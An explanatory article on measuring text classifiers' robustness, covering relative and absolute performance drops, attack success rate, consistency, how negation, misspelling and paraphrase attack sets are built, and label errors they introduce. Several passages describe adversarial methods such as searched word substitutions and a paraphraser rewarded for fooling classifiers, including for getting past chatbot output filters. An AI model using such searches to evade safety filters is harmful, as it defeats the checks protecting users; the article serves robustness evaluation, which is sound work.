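# Measuring the robustness of text classifiers by relative performance drops under negation, spelling and paraphrase attacks

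## What does a drop between a clean and an altered test set measure?

Text classification is the task of giving a text one label from a fixed list, such as marking an email as spam or not spam, or a film review as positive or negative. The classifier may be a fine-tuned encoder, which is a fairly small language model trained further on labelled examples of a single task, or a large language model instructed to answer with one of the labels. Either kind can do well on a standard test and still mislabel a text because of a misspelt word or a pointless extra clause. Robustness usually means a classifier's ability to keep answering correctly when the wording changes in ways that should not affect the label. Researchers commonly measure it by testing the classifier on the original texts and on altered copies, then reporting how far the score falls.

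Much of this work uses natural language inference (NLI). The classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from MultiNLI, a large public NLI dataset. The premise is "We're going to try something different this morning, said Jon" and the hypothesis is "Jon decided to try a new approach". The correct label is entailment, but one of the best systems of the time predicted contradiction.

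In stance detection, a different task, the classifier predicts whether a comment's author is for or against a given topic or claim. *Stance Detection Benchmark* (Schiller, Daxenberger and Gurevych, 2020) reproduces an item in which the topic is "School Day Should Be Extended", the comment is "So much easier for parents!" and the correct label is support. The comment never mentions school, so the classifier has to infer what would be easier.

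### Scoring the answers

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of items that the classifier labels correctly. It works well only when the labels are about equally common. One of the stance datasets that Schiller and colleagues use, arc, has four labels, but 75% of its items are labelled "unrelated". A program that always answered "unrelated" would reach 75% accuracy.

Macro F1 corrects for this. For each label, precision is the share of items given that label that were labelled correctly, and recall is the share of items truly belonging to that label that received it. The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores over all labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. The program that always answers "unrelated" has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 1 on that label, for an F1 of about 0.86. It scores zero on the other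 three labels, so its macro F1 is 0.21, which matches what Schiller and colleagues report for this strategy on arc. They chose macro F1 as their general metric because most of their datasets are similarly imbalanced.

A score needs to be compared with chance level, the score that guessing would reach on the same dataset with the same metric. For accuracy, *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) sets chance level at 1/k for k labels, so 33% for three-way NLI. By comparison, the open language model OLMo 3 32B reached 89.3% on MultiNLI and 61.6% on ANLI, an NLI collection whose writers tried to fool strong models. For macro F1, chance level depends on the label frequencies as well as the number of labels, so random guessing scores 0.50 on one of the stance datasets and 0.18 on another. It also depends on the method of guessing. On a stance dataset with two fairly balanced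 labels, random answers score 0.50, while always giving the more common label scores only 0.34.

### From two scores to a drop

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021) define the procedure formally in *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*. They train a classifier on ordinary text and score it on the clean test set, which contains the original items with their correct labels. Then they apply one kind of alteration to the test items, keep the labels, and score the same classifier on this attack set. One alteration imitates typing errors, for example by changing "rare" to "rarw" in the sentence "His quiet and straightforward demeanor was rare then and would be today". They don't retrain the classifier between the two tests, so any difference in score comes from the change in the text.

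The drop measures robustness only if the altered sentences keep their correct labels. If an alteration changes a sentence's meaning so that the original label no longer fits, a classifier that labels the new sentence correctly is marked wrong. How often this happens depends on how the altered copies are made. Zhang and colleagues therefore use only alterations that they consider label-consistent and that a program can produce in bulk without access to the classifier's internals.

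Take an invented NLI test of 100 items. A classifier labels 80 of them correctly in their original form and 72 after the alteration. Its clean score c is 80%, its attacked score p is 72%, and there are two ordinary ways to state the loss:

- absolute drop = c − p = 8 percentage points
- relative drop = (c − p) ÷ c = 8 ÷ 80 = 10%

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, call the relative drop the performance drop rate (PDR) and write it in the equivalent form 1 − p/c. They altered the instructions given to a language model rather than the text being classified, and they compared results across tasks as different as sentiment analysis and translation, which have different metrics and typical scores. They thought absolute drops might not be comparable across these tasks. Both the absolute and relative drops can also be negative. GPT-4 had an average PDR of −0.03 on MultiNLI, so it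 did slightly better with the altered instructions.

It is not always clear whether a published drop is absolute or relative. A survey by Kumar and Mishra (2025), *Robustness in Large Language Models*, defines the drop as a difference that may be "absolute or percentage", and gives "a 20% accuracy drop" as an example of poor generalisation. From a starting accuracy of 80%, that could be a fall to 60% (absolute) or 64% (relative). The choice can also change which of two classifiers has the larger drop.

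### Fixed attack sets and searched attacks

Naik and colleagues built their attack sets once and ran every system on them. For the negation set, they added the words "and false is not true" to the hypothesis of every item in the MultiNLI development set. The added words are true whatever the premise, so the label should not change. The two systems with the highest clean scores got 74.2% and 73.7% on the part of the data whose genres match the training material. On the negation set, they scored 39.5% and 52.4%. Because the attack set was fixed, both systems faced the same altered sentences, and the 13-point gap reflects a difference between the systems.

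Other attacks have no fixed set of altered texts. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that change one or more words in a sentence, query the classifier and try again until it errs. The altered sentence is then specific to the classifier attacked. Such a search shows how badly that classifier can do if an opponent picks the change. This matters for a misinformation detector or a filter on a chatbot's output, where somebody may be actively looking for wording that gets through.

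The drop measured under a searched attack depends on how well the attack searches for successful changes. Xu and colleagues ran four attacks on the same kind of BERT classifier (BERT is a widely used encoder) with the same news dataset. The weakest attack found a successful change for 19.3% of sentences and the strongest for 84.4%. A low figure may mean that the classifier is robust or that the search stopped too early, so it gives only a minimum for the damage a determined opponent could do.

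Searched attacks also compare classifiers unfairly when the search ran against only one of them. *DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) built 10,093 edited inputs against Jev, a model that turns instructions and observations directly into choices and scores, and then gave the same edits, unchanged, to five other models. At least one edit succeeded on 69.7% of the items that Jev had originally answered correctly. For the other five models, the figure was between 38.9% and 51.9%. This gap does not show that Jev is the weakest of the six, because the edits were tailored to it. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-4 with instructions they had crafted against ChatGPT, because searching against GPT-4 was too expensive. GPT-4 lost 8% on average and ChatGPT 18%, but the researchers warn that GPT-4's apparent robustness may come from attacks that transferred poorly.

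Fixed sets have a milder form of this bias. Naik and colleagues chose which weaknesses to test by reading the errors of the best sentence encoder then available for MultiNLI, and that same system fell to 39.5%. Every system was tested on the same items, but the choice of attack was not wholly neutral. Fixed sets are still much better for ranking classifiers, though a search is better for judging how one classifier performs under hostile use.

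### Attack success rate and consistency

A drop is a net figure. In the invented test, the fall from 80 to 72 correct answers could mean that eight answers went wrong and nothing else moved. But answers can also move the other way. Suppose that 12 of the 80 right answers turned wrong, that 4 of the 20 wrong answers turned right, and that 3 more switched from one wrong label to the other:

| | Right after alteration | Wrong after alteration | Total |
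|---|---|---|---|
| Right on clean text | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Wrong on clean text | 4 | 16 (13 with the same label, 3 with a new one) | 20 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

The attack success rate is the share of previously correct answers that become wrong, here 12 ÷ 80, or 15%. It does not account for wrong answers that become correct. With one altered copy of each item, the relative drop in accuracy equals the attack success rate minus these newly correct answers as a share of the answers that were correct on the clean set, here 15% − 5% = 10%. The relative drop can therefore never be larger than the attack success rate, and the two are equal only when no wrong answer becomes correct.

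Consistency is the share of all answers that stay the same, whether right or wrong. Here 68 right answers and 13 wrong ones did not change, so consistency is 81%. Unlike the drop and the attack success rate, it is affected by the three answers that changed from one wrong label to another. Developers can also measure it on unlabelled text, because it doesn't depend on the correct labels. Kumar and Mishra describe a more general version for inputs with several variants, which is the average proportion of answer pairs that agree. Some researchers instead report the flip rate, the share of answers that change, which is 19% here.

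Two classifiers with the same drop can differ greatly in how many of their answers change. A second classifier could also go from 80 to 72 correct answers by losing 28 right answers and correcting all 20 wrong ones. Its drops would match the first classifier's, at 8 points and 10%, but its attack success rate would be 35% and its consistency 52%, making its individual answers far less dependable.

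Consistency doesn't show that a classifier works. One that answered "neutral" to everything would be perfectly consistent, with a drop and an attack success rate of zero. *ACTS* (2026), a benchmark for programs that identify ciphers, notes a real form of this problem, in which a method can look robust to changes in a file's content because it ignores the content. All of these measures should therefore be reported with the clean score.

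A drop in accuracy also does not show which labels the model chose instead. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted every noun from MultiNLI items, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most frequent answer to 87% of them, against 52% on clean text. Deleting nouns removes information and is not meant to leave the task intact, so a loss of accuracy is expected. But part of that loss came from the model giving a single label more often, which can only be seen by counting the answers by label.

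Comparing attack success rates across papers also takes some care, because the number of attempts per item varies. Lan and colleagues define the rate in two ways. One counts an item as lost if any of its altered versions fools the model, and the other counts every version separately. If one version out of five succeeds, the rate for that item is 100% under the first definition and 20% under the second.

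### Several measures in one study

Current work often reports several of these figures together. In *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier that tags medical articles by type, such as case report or randomised controlled trial. An article can have several of the 61 labels, so they counted correct answers label by label. In 33,205 test articles, they replaced every topical term that their software recognised with another of the same kind. This could change "colorectal cancer" to "bladder tumour", but it left "case-control study" unchanged. They then deleted, inserted or swapped some words at random.

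The paper compares the existing classifier with three retrained versions. One was trained on articles with the medical terms masked, one was trained with a penalty for encoding the medical topic, and one combined both methods. F1 here means micro F1, which pools all label decisions before computing the score. Calibration error is the average gap between the classifier's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better. The paper reports only absolute drops, so the relative drops here are calculated from its published scores.

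| Training | Clean F1 | Attacked F1 | Absolute drop (points) | Relative drop | Attack success rate | Calibration error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing classifier | 0.668 | 0.573 | 9.5 | 14.2% | 25.41% | 0.166 |
| Masking | 0.668 | 0.601 | 6.7 | 10.0% | 20.55% | 0.183 |
| Topic penalty | 0.671 | 0.576 | 9.5 | 14.2% | 25.31% | 0.162 |
| Both | 0.671 | 0.604 | 6.7 | 10.0% | 19.94% | 0.176 |

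Measured by either drop, masking improves robustness and the topic penalty has no effect. The attack success rates show the same pattern, except that the combined method does slightly better than masking alone, while the two tie on the drops. Both versions with masking keep more of their F1 than the existing classifier, but they have higher calibration error, so their confidence scores are less trustworthy. A user who acts only on confident answers might reasonably choose a different classifier from a user who acts on every answer.

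Under attack, the existing classifier's precision fell only slightly, from 0.677 to 0.649, while its recall fell from 0.658 to 0.513. The attack mainly made the classifier miss correct labels, which F1 alone doesn't show. Recall fell by 22% in relative terms, less than the attack success rate of 25.41%, because of repairs. For every 100 labels that the classifier got right on clean text, it lost about 25 under attack and gained about 3 that it had missed before. Ming and colleagues give no consistency figure, so wrong labels that appeared or disappeared under attack can be seen only through their effect on precision.

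## How are negation, spelling and paraphrase attack sets made, and are their labels still right?

Researchers usually make an attack set with a short program or a language model, because writing thousands of altered texts by hand would be slow and expensive. The program or model changes each test item, and the altered text keeps the original label. Nobody checks that label unless the researchers arrange it separately. The label is more likely to still be right after some kinds of change than after others.

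### Adding a negation

In their negation set, Naik and colleagues added a tautology, a statement that is true in every possible situation. One of their items has the premise "Possibly no other country has had such a turbulent history".

- Hypothesis before: "The country's history has been turbulent."
- Hypothesis after: "The country's history has been turbulent and false is not true."

Their argument that the label stays correct comes from propositional logic. A tautology is always true, so a hypothesis joined to one by "and" is true exactly when the original hypothesis is true. If the premise entails, contradicts or leaves open the original hypothesis, it therefore does the same to the new one. The same reasoning works for a tautology attached to the premise.

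Naik and colleagues also made a set with "and true is true" at the end of each hypothesis. This phrase contains no negation word, so the set serves as a control. If the word "not" were misleading the classifiers, the negation set should produce more wrong "contradiction" answers than the original test. It produced more wrong "neutral" answers instead, and the researchers suspect that the extra words mattered more than the negation. A drop on this kind of negation set is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has trouble with negation itself.

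The logical argument suits NLI because the labels are defined by truth. A sentiment or stance label describes the writer's attitude, so copying the original label to the altered text relies on the informal point that "false is not true" expresses no opinion about a film or a policy. That seems safe enough, even if the sentence reads oddly. The point matters for Schiller and colleagues, who applied the attack to stance detection.

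Negating the sentence itself can change its correct label. In *FLUKE*, a suite of robustness tests, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) turned sentences like "They were afraid of the robots" into "They were not afraid of the robots" and asked people to relabel them. The correct label had changed for 53% of the negated sentiment items, 41% of items in a task about contradictions in dialogue, and 49% of items in a task about whom a pronoun refers to. The researchers scored the models against the new labels. Under the old sentiment labels, a model that labeled every negated sentence correctly would have scored 47%, and its apparent drop of 53 points would have come entirely from the outdated labels.

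A recipe can change a text's meaning without this being obvious. *NL-Augmenter*, by Dhole, Gangal and colleagues (2021), collects 117 text-altering programs from many researchers. One deletes "not" after an auxiliary verb, and its contributors state that the result has the opposite meaning. Another replaces an even number of adjectives or adverbs with their antonyms, on the theory that the reversals cancel out. In the example given, someone who is "able" to recommend films about "beautiful" minds becomes "unable" to recommend films about "ugly" minds, which plainly changes the meaning.

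When an attack changes the correct labels, the change in score is hard to interpret as a measure of robustness, even if the labels are updated. *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025) altered the numbers in fact-checked claims and asked language models whether each claim was true or false. Replacing "25 percent" with "between 20 and 30 percent" keeps a true claim true, while "between 30 and 40 percent" makes it false. GPT-5 scored 76.2% on the unaltered true claims and 73.4% with ranges that kept them true, a drop of 2.8 points. With ranges that made the claims false, it scored 92.0%, a gain of 15.9 points. Because every correct answer had changed from "true" to "false", a model that readily answers "false" could score higher without understanding the claims any better.

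### Misspelling words

For their spelling set, Naik and colleagues picked one word at random from the hypothesis. They then either swapped two adjacent letters or replaced one letter with its neighbour on an English keyboard.

- Before: "I saw Tipper with him at the movie."
- After: "I saw Tipper with him at teh movie."

The choice of which words can be misspelled can affect the score. Naik and colleagues tried errors only in function words (conjunctions, pronouns and articles) and only in content words (nouns and adjectives), and saw no considerable overall difference. But the system with the highest clean score got 43.0% with swapped letters in any word, 47.7% with keyboard errors in any word, and 51.1% with errors only in content words, which matches the figure in the paper's main results. These scores differ by up to 8 points, although all three versions misspell a single word.

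*Benchmarking Popular Classification Models' Robustness to Random and Targeted Corruptions*, by Desai, Tamilselvam and colleagues (2020), excludes stopwords, common words such as "the" and "at", because they carry little meaning, so the "teh" in the example above could not occur in their sets. They use more kinds of error, including missing letters ("prblem"), repeated letters ("pproblem") and homophones ("there" for "their"). They pick the words either at random or with LIME, a method that estimates which words most influenced a classifier's answer. Targeting usually lowers performance more, but different words are then altered for each classifier. The original texts in their four datasets already had typo rates between 1.8% and 10.7%.

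Spelling attacks in different papers can also differ greatly in the number of errors per text. Naik and colleagues make one error per hypothesis, whereas Butter Fingers, a program in *NL-Augmenter*, scatters keyboard errors through the whole text. In its 24-word example sentence, five words contain a wrong letter, such as "coffwe" for "coffee". Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found in *Brittlebench*, a set of altered benchmarks for language models, that adding more errors of the same kind lowers scores further.

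Most misspellings don't change the correct label because readers can tell which word the writer meant. Some produce a different real word, as when a letter swap turns "united" into "untied" or "casual" into "causal", and homophone errors always do. Context usually shows which word was meant, though a short text may not provide enough of it. With enough errors, a text becomes unreadable and no label is clearly correct.

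### Paraphrasing

Back-translation is a simple way to paraphrase a large test set. A program translates each text into another language and back, which usually changes some of the wording. Dhole and colleagues describe a version that translates English into German and back, and users can produce other variants by changing the language or the translation model. Translation systems are designed to preserve meaning, but nothing in the procedure checks that the label still fits the new text.

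Researchers can also use a model trained specifically to paraphrase. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) trained such a model further, rewarding it for fooling a classifier. The retrained model fooled the classifier much more often than the original. But in a small human check on sentences from Financial PhraseBank, a financial sentiment dataset, it kept the correct label in only 59% of cases, compared with 100% for the original, so some of its success came from changing what the sentences meant.

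Researchers now often ask a large language model to do the rewriting. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) prompts a model for five paraphrases of each benchmark question that preserve its meaning and avoid negations. Avoiding negations stops a paraphrase attack from turning into a negation attack. The model refused to paraphrase 31 of 53,966 questions (about 0.06%), typically because of explicit language. Refusals could be much more common in a dataset of abusive comments, and the missing items would probably be the most abusive ones.

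*How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026) asked models whether a table or figure supported or refuted each of a set of claims from scientific papers. Before the test, a language model rewrote the claims under several instructions, such as to improve the fluency or make the tone more cautious.

- Before: "46.6% of participants were primary school graduates"
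- After, for fluency: "46.6 % of the participants had completed primary school"
- After, for a cautious tone: "approximately 46.6% of participants had completed primary school"

The fluent version makes the same claim as the original, but the cautious version makes a weaker one that would still be true if the table showed 46.9%. A model may therefore be right to become more inclined to call the cautious version supported. Wu and colleagues found this shift in all 11 models they tested, although accuracy mostly did not change significantly.

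Paraphrasing with a language model may also make a text easier to classify. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-4o to paraphrase multiple-choice questions and found that most models lost little accuracy, while some open-weight models occasionally gained accuracy. The models may be robust to paraphrase, but Romanou and colleagues also suggest that GPT-4o may have put the questions into more standard language, or that models do better on model-written text. Comparing these results with results on human-written paraphrases of the same questions would help separate these explanations.

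A paraphrase can also be unrealistic. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), human annotators agreed that changing "The family with young kids" to "The family alongside young kids" had this effect. The label may still be correct, but the item no longer tests robustness to ordinary rewording. Schiller and colleagues therefore estimate a correctness ratio for their attack sets that counts only items altered as intended, with meaning and label intact.

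### Checking the labels

The most direct way to check the labels is to have people label a sample of altered texts without knowing the original labels, then compare the two. Naik and colleagues did this with three annotators. Their labels matched the originals for 91% of items in the set that adds "and true is true" after the hypothesis, and for 85% in the set that repeats this phrase five times after the premise. The paper gives no separate figure for the negation set, so the closest evidence is the 91%, because the negation set differs from the first "true is true" set by only a few words. The researchers also checked the grammar of 100 altered examples and found errors in two, both unrelated to the alteration. They report no human check of the spelling set.

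People also disagree about unaltered NLI items, so the 91% figure does not mean that the alteration ruined 9% of the labels. Naik and colleagues consider their figures similar to the agreement reported for MultiNLI itself. It would be better to have the same annotators label the original items too. If they matched 92% of the labels before the alteration and 91% after it, the alteration would account for only about one percentage point of the disagreement.

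Otmakhova and colleagues checked their items in two stages. Annotators first judged whether each text was fluent and altered as instructed, and 73% of the negated texts passed. Annotators then labelled the remaining texts without seeing the old labels, and the researchers discarded any that had become ambiguous. The whole process cost 7,233 euros and produced about 6,800 usable items, at just over one euro each. That price is affordable for a small attack set but expensive for one with tens of thousands of items.

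The answer also depends on what the judges are asked. Four researchers checked 282 rewrites for Wu and colleagues and considered 81.8% of them consistent in meaning with the original. The rate ranged from 74.5% for rewrites intended to impress reviewers to 90.0% for claims with one decorative word added. The judges often disagreed about which rewrites had failed. Their kappa, a measure of agreement (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was only 0.25. Kappa tends to be low when nearly all answers are the same, and Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to this, was 0.71. The overall rate is therefore more trustworthy than any list of failed rewrites based on these judgements.

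Romanou and colleagues reached a much higher figure, with 99.8% of judged cases preserving all crucial information. They asked a narrower question, which was whether the correct answer was unchanged and the text still contained the information needed to find it. This question is more relevant to measuring a drop in accuracy, because a small change in meaning does not matter if the label is still correct. They used a language model to judge every kind of alteration, and three experts to judge those most likely to damage a text, such as typos. GPT-4o both wrote and judged the paraphrases, so the human checks are the more independent evidence.

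Model judges can also give different verdicts on whether a paraphrase keeps its meaning. *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026) used two judges to assess the same 250 paraphrased social media profiles. GPT-4.1 marked 6 (2.4%) as having lost their original meaning, and Gemini 2.0 Flash marked 20 (8.0%).

Labels are much less reliable after searched attacks. *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacks on text classifiers, includes one that replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic" and so turned a negative text positive. When crowdworkers checked a sample, about 81% of the attacked texts in the abuse datasets had kept their label, compared with only 48% to 52% in the sentiment datasets. One adjective can decide the sentiment of a short review, which may explain the difference. Attacks made by people often change the label too. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level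 Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people changed words to fool a sentiment classifier, and only 58% of their successful alterations kept the intended sentiment.

Attack sets made by search contain wrong labels partly because the search selects texts whose correct label has changed. Suppose that altering 100 texts changes the correct label of 10. A good classifier gives the new label to all 10 and makes real mistakes on 5 of the other 90. A search that keeps only the texts whose answers changed will keep these 15, and the classifier was right on two-thirds of them. A fixed attack set contains all 100 texts whatever the classifier answers, so only 10% of its labels are wrong.

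### How wrong labels inflate a drop

If 10% of the labels in an attack set have become wrong, a perfect classifier's score falls from 100% to 90%. The classifier still answers every altered text correctly, but the scoring program marks it wrong on that 10%.

The effect is smaller for an imperfect classifier. Suppose the task has two labels and the classifier's true accuracy, a, is the same before and after the alteration. On mislabelled items, it loses credit for correct answers but gains credit for mistakes, which match the wrong label. If it is equally accurate on the correctly labelled 90% of items and the mislabelled 10%, its measured score is 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a).

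| True accuracy, before and after | Measured attacked score | Absolute drop (points) | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 10 | 10.0% |
| 90% | 82% | 8 | 8.9% |
| 80% | 74% | 6 | 7.5% |
| 60% | 58% | 2 | 3.3% |

The alteration harmed none of these classifiers, yet the best one appears the least robust by either measure. The same faulty attack set will therefore produce larger false drops as classifiers improve. With more than two labels, a classifier's mistake is less likely to match the wrong label by chance, so the false relative drop moves closer to 10% for every classifier. Labels that were already wrong in the clean set matter less, because they lower both the clean and the attack scores.

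If the share of wrong labels, w, is known, the two-label formula can be reversed to estimate the true accuracy as (p − w) ÷ (1 − 2w), where p is the measured score. A measured 74% with w at 10% gives back the correct 80%. The estimate is accurate only if w is. If w were 2.4% or 8.0%, the two failure rates from the model judges above, the same 74% would become 75.2% or 78.6%, respectively.

### How much of the test set changes

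Many recipes cannot alter every text. For example, a program that replaces city names leaves a review unchanged if it mentions no city. Dhole and colleagues therefore report a transformation rate, the share of sentences that a program changed, beside each loss in score. They describe the loss as a percentage drop, but their figures are in percentage points. A fall from 94% to 56% appears as 38, although the relative drop is 40%.

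The transformation rate matters because unchanged texts get the same answers as before, assuming that the classifier always answers the same text in the same way. They add nothing to the drop. If a share t of the items has changed, then:

measured drop = t × drop on the changed items

If the program changed 40% of the set, a classifier that loses 20 points of accuracy on the changed items will lose only 8 points on the whole set. Multiplying the drop on the changed items by the share of items changed gives the exact absolute drop in accuracy. The same calculation works for the relative drop only if clean accuracy is the same on the changed items as on the whole set. For macro F1, which is not an average over items, it gives only a rough estimate.

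Some results from *NL-Augmenter* mean little until the drop in accuracy is divided by the share of sentences changed. One program changed only 1% of the sentences in SST-2, a dataset of short film reviews, and accuracy didn't fall. It could have fallen by only about one point even if the classifier had got every changed sentence wrong. On the same dataset, programs based on translation changed 99% of sentences and lowered accuracy by 11 points on average, while programs that changed individual words altered 67% and lowered it by 5.8 points. Dividing by these shares gives drops of about 11.1 and 8.7 points, which reduces the gap by more than half. The correction is approximate because these figures are averages over several programs.

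The rate can also expose mistakes. For one program that adds text, the published tables list a transformation rate of 0 on SST-2 but a loss of 94 points. A classifier cannot lose 94 points on unchanged sentences, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong.

Researchers can instead leave out the items they could not alter, as long as they calculate the clean score on only the remaining items, as Otmakhova and colleagues do. Aarnes and Setty had 260 true claims, but could replace exact numbers with rounded ones in only 170 of them. GPT-5's clean score of 76.2% corresponds to 198 correct answers out of all 260, and its 75.3% on the rounded versions corresponds to 128 out of 170. The 0.9-point difference therefore mixes the effect of rounding with any difference in difficulty between the two groups of claims.

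### What a report needs to state

To make a drop comparable with others, researchers need to state which part of the input they altered. In NLI, for example, Naik and colleagues add negations and spelling errors to the hypothesis, while Dhole and colleagues alter only the premise. Researchers should also report which words were eligible for change, how many changes they made per text, what share of items they changed and whether the unchanged items stayed in the set. For paraphrases, they should name the translation system or language model and include the prompt. For labels, they should report who checked them, how many items the checkers saw, what question they answered and how often their answers matched the original labels.

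Researchers should also state whether the figure describes one attack or the worst of several. Romanou and colleagues report the largest drop within each group of alterations. For changes to words and spacing, that drop was 6.5 points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, averaged over six benchmarks, although typos alone lowered its score by only about 2% on one of them. Publishing the altered texts is the most useful step, because other researchers can then test new classifiers on the same items and check the labels.

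## When do absolute and relative drops rank classifiers differently?

Researchers can combine a classifier's clean score, c, and attacked score, p, into several measures of loss, and these can disagree about which of two classifiers is more robust. The absolute drop is c − p, and the relative drop, or PDR, is (c − p) ÷ c. The relative rise in errors is (c − p) ÷ (100 − c), with both scores in per cent.

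The absolute drop is the number of points a classifier loses under attack. The relative drop divides that loss by the classifier's score before the attack, and the relative rise in errors divides it by the error rate before the attack. The rise in errors makes sense for accuracy, where every answer that isn't correct is an error, but not for macro F1, because 1 minus macro F1 is not an error rate.

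### Three measures on one negation test

The negation test by Naik and colleagues contains a real disagreement. CH, a combination of several neural networks, had the best overall result in a 2017 NLI competition. CBOW is a simple baseline that adds up numerical representations of the words in a sentence and ignores their order. Both are long obsolete, but the arithmetic is the same for any classifier. These are their scores on the part of the data whose genres match the training material:

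| System | Clean score | Attacked score | Absolute drop (points) | Relative drop | Rise in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CH | 73.7% | 52.4% | 21.3 | 28.9% | 81% |
| CBOW | 63.5% | 43.7% | 19.8 | 31.2% | 54% |

CH loses more points than CBOW but a smaller share of its clean score. Its error rate also increases by a much larger proportion, from 26.3% to 47.6%, while CBOW's rises from 36.5% to 56.3%. CH is therefore more robust than CBOW by relative drop, but less robust by absolute drop and by growth in error rate.

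The order also reverses on the other half of the data, whose genres the systems had not seen in training. There CH loses 20.6 points (28.3%) and CBOW 20.0 points (31.2%), so CH has the larger absolute drop but the smaller relative one. The 0.6-point difference in absolute drops is too small to conclude much from about the systems.

Naik and colleagues tested six systems, and CBOW's robustness rank depends heavily on the measure. It ranks second most robust by absolute drop, fourth by relative drop and first by rise in errors. CH ranks third, second and fifth on the same measures. Only the system with the highest clean score keeps the same rank on all three, and it ranks last because its score falls far more than any other system's.

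### When the order reverses

Suppose classifier A has a higher clean score than classifier B, and both lose points under the attack. Let c(A) and c(B) be their clean scores, and d(A) and d(B) their absolute drops.

If A loses fewer points than B, it also has the smaller relative drop, because it divides a smaller loss by a larger score. The two measures can therefore disagree only if A loses more points, which means that d(A) ÷ d(B) is greater than 1. For A to have the smaller relative drop all the same, d(A) ÷ c(A) must be less than d(B) ÷ c(B). Multiplying both sides by c(A) and dividing by d(B) turns this into d(A) ÷ d(B) < c(A) ÷ c(B). The order therefore reverses exactly when:

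1 < d(A) ÷ d(B) < c(A) ÷ c(B)

CH's drop is 1.08 times CBOW's (21.3 ÷ 19.8), and its clean score is 1.16 times CBOW's (73.7 ÷ 63.5). Given CBOW's results, absolute and relative drops would have ranked the two classifiers differently for any CH drop between 19.8 and 23.0 points.

The same reasoning gives a lower limit for the rise in errors, (100 − c(A)) ÷ (100 − c(B)), which is always below 1. Together, the limits show which classifier each measure would call more robust:

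| d(A) ÷ d(B) | By absolute drop | By relative drop | By rise in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below (100 − c(A)) ÷ (100 − c(B)) | A | A | A |
| Between that limit and 1 | A | A | B |
| Between 1 and c(A) ÷ c(B) | B | A | B |
| Above c(A) ÷ c(B) | B | B | B |

The limits for the ratio of CH's loss to CBOW's are 0.72, 1 and 1.16. When Naik and colleagues added "and true is true" five times after the premise, CH lost 10.0 points and CBOW 15.5, a ratio of 0.65, so CH is more robust by every measure. With spelling errors, CH lost 5.4 points and CBOW 3.2, a ratio of 1.69, so CBOW is more robust by every measure. Of the three tests, only negation has a ratio between 0.72 and 1.16, where the choice of measure changes which classifier ranks as more robust.

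The table also shows that whenever the measures disagree, the relative drop ranks the classifier with the higher clean score as more robust, while the rise in errors favors the other one. Reporting only relative drops therefore favors strong classifiers in close cases.

Absolute and relative drops rarely rank classifiers differently when their clean scores are similar. The four versions that Ming and colleagues compared had clean F1 scores of 0.668 or 0.671, a ratio of 1.004. The two measures could rank a pair of these versions differently only if their absolute drops were within half a per cent of each other. But if two classifiers had clean scores of 90% and 45%, the stronger one could lose almost twice as many points and still have the smaller relative drop.

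Such gaps are common when researchers compare a fine-tuned classifier with a prompted language model. In *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers that identify what a user wants from a voice assistant, such as "set alarm" for the request "wake me up at five am this week". They replaced some words in the requests with synonyms. JointBERT, a fine-tuned encoder, fell from 90.43% to 78.29%, and GPT-3.5, prompted with a few examples, fell from 65.54% to 54.59%. JointBERT lost more points (12.1 against 11.0) but a smaller share of its original score (13.4% against 16.7%). JointBERT's errors more than doubled, while GPT-3.5's rose by about a third.

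The same models also had to mark which words in a request gave details such as the time or date. JointBERT's F1 on this task fell by 6.1 points from 80.83, while GPT-3.5's fell by only 2.9 points from 34.43. JointBERT again had the smaller relative drop, at 7.5% against 8.3%, because its starting score was much higher.

A reversal in ranking can affect a paper's conclusions. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *J&H*, gave language models the facts of Chinese criminal cases and asked them to choose the right charge from four. One attack added a sentence in which a law student named a wrong charge. Farui, a model built for legal work, fell from 84.9% to 67.6%, and GPT-3.5 fell from 67.1% to 51.4%. The researchers conclude that the legal model is more robust than the general ones. On this attack, only the relative drops support that conclusion, because Farui had a smaller relative drop than GPT-3.5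 (20.4% against 23.4%) but a larger absolute drop (17.3 points against 15.7).

### The case for the relative drop

Zhu and colleagues introduced the PDR to compare tasks that use different metrics. For example, classification can be scored by accuracy and translation by BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Suppose an attack lowers a classifier's accuracy from 95 to 89 and a translation model's BLEU score from 30 to 24. Both lose 6 points, but the translation model loses a fifth of its score and the classifier about a sixteenth. Averaging the absolute drops would count the two losses equally.

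*Too Big to Fool* (2024) makes the same argument for models tested with a single metric. If one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 60% to 55%, the paper holds that the absolute drops differ in importance even though both are 5 percentage points. The relative drops are 6.25% and 8.33%, so the weaker model appears to be hit harder.

The same example gives the opposite ranking if we divide by the clean error rate instead of the clean score. The stronger model's error rate rises from 20% to 25%, an increase of a quarter, while the weaker model's rises from 40% to 45%, an increase of an eighth. The relative increase in errors is therefore twice as large for the stronger model. Dividing by the clean score is a reasonable choice, but the example gives no reason to prefer it.

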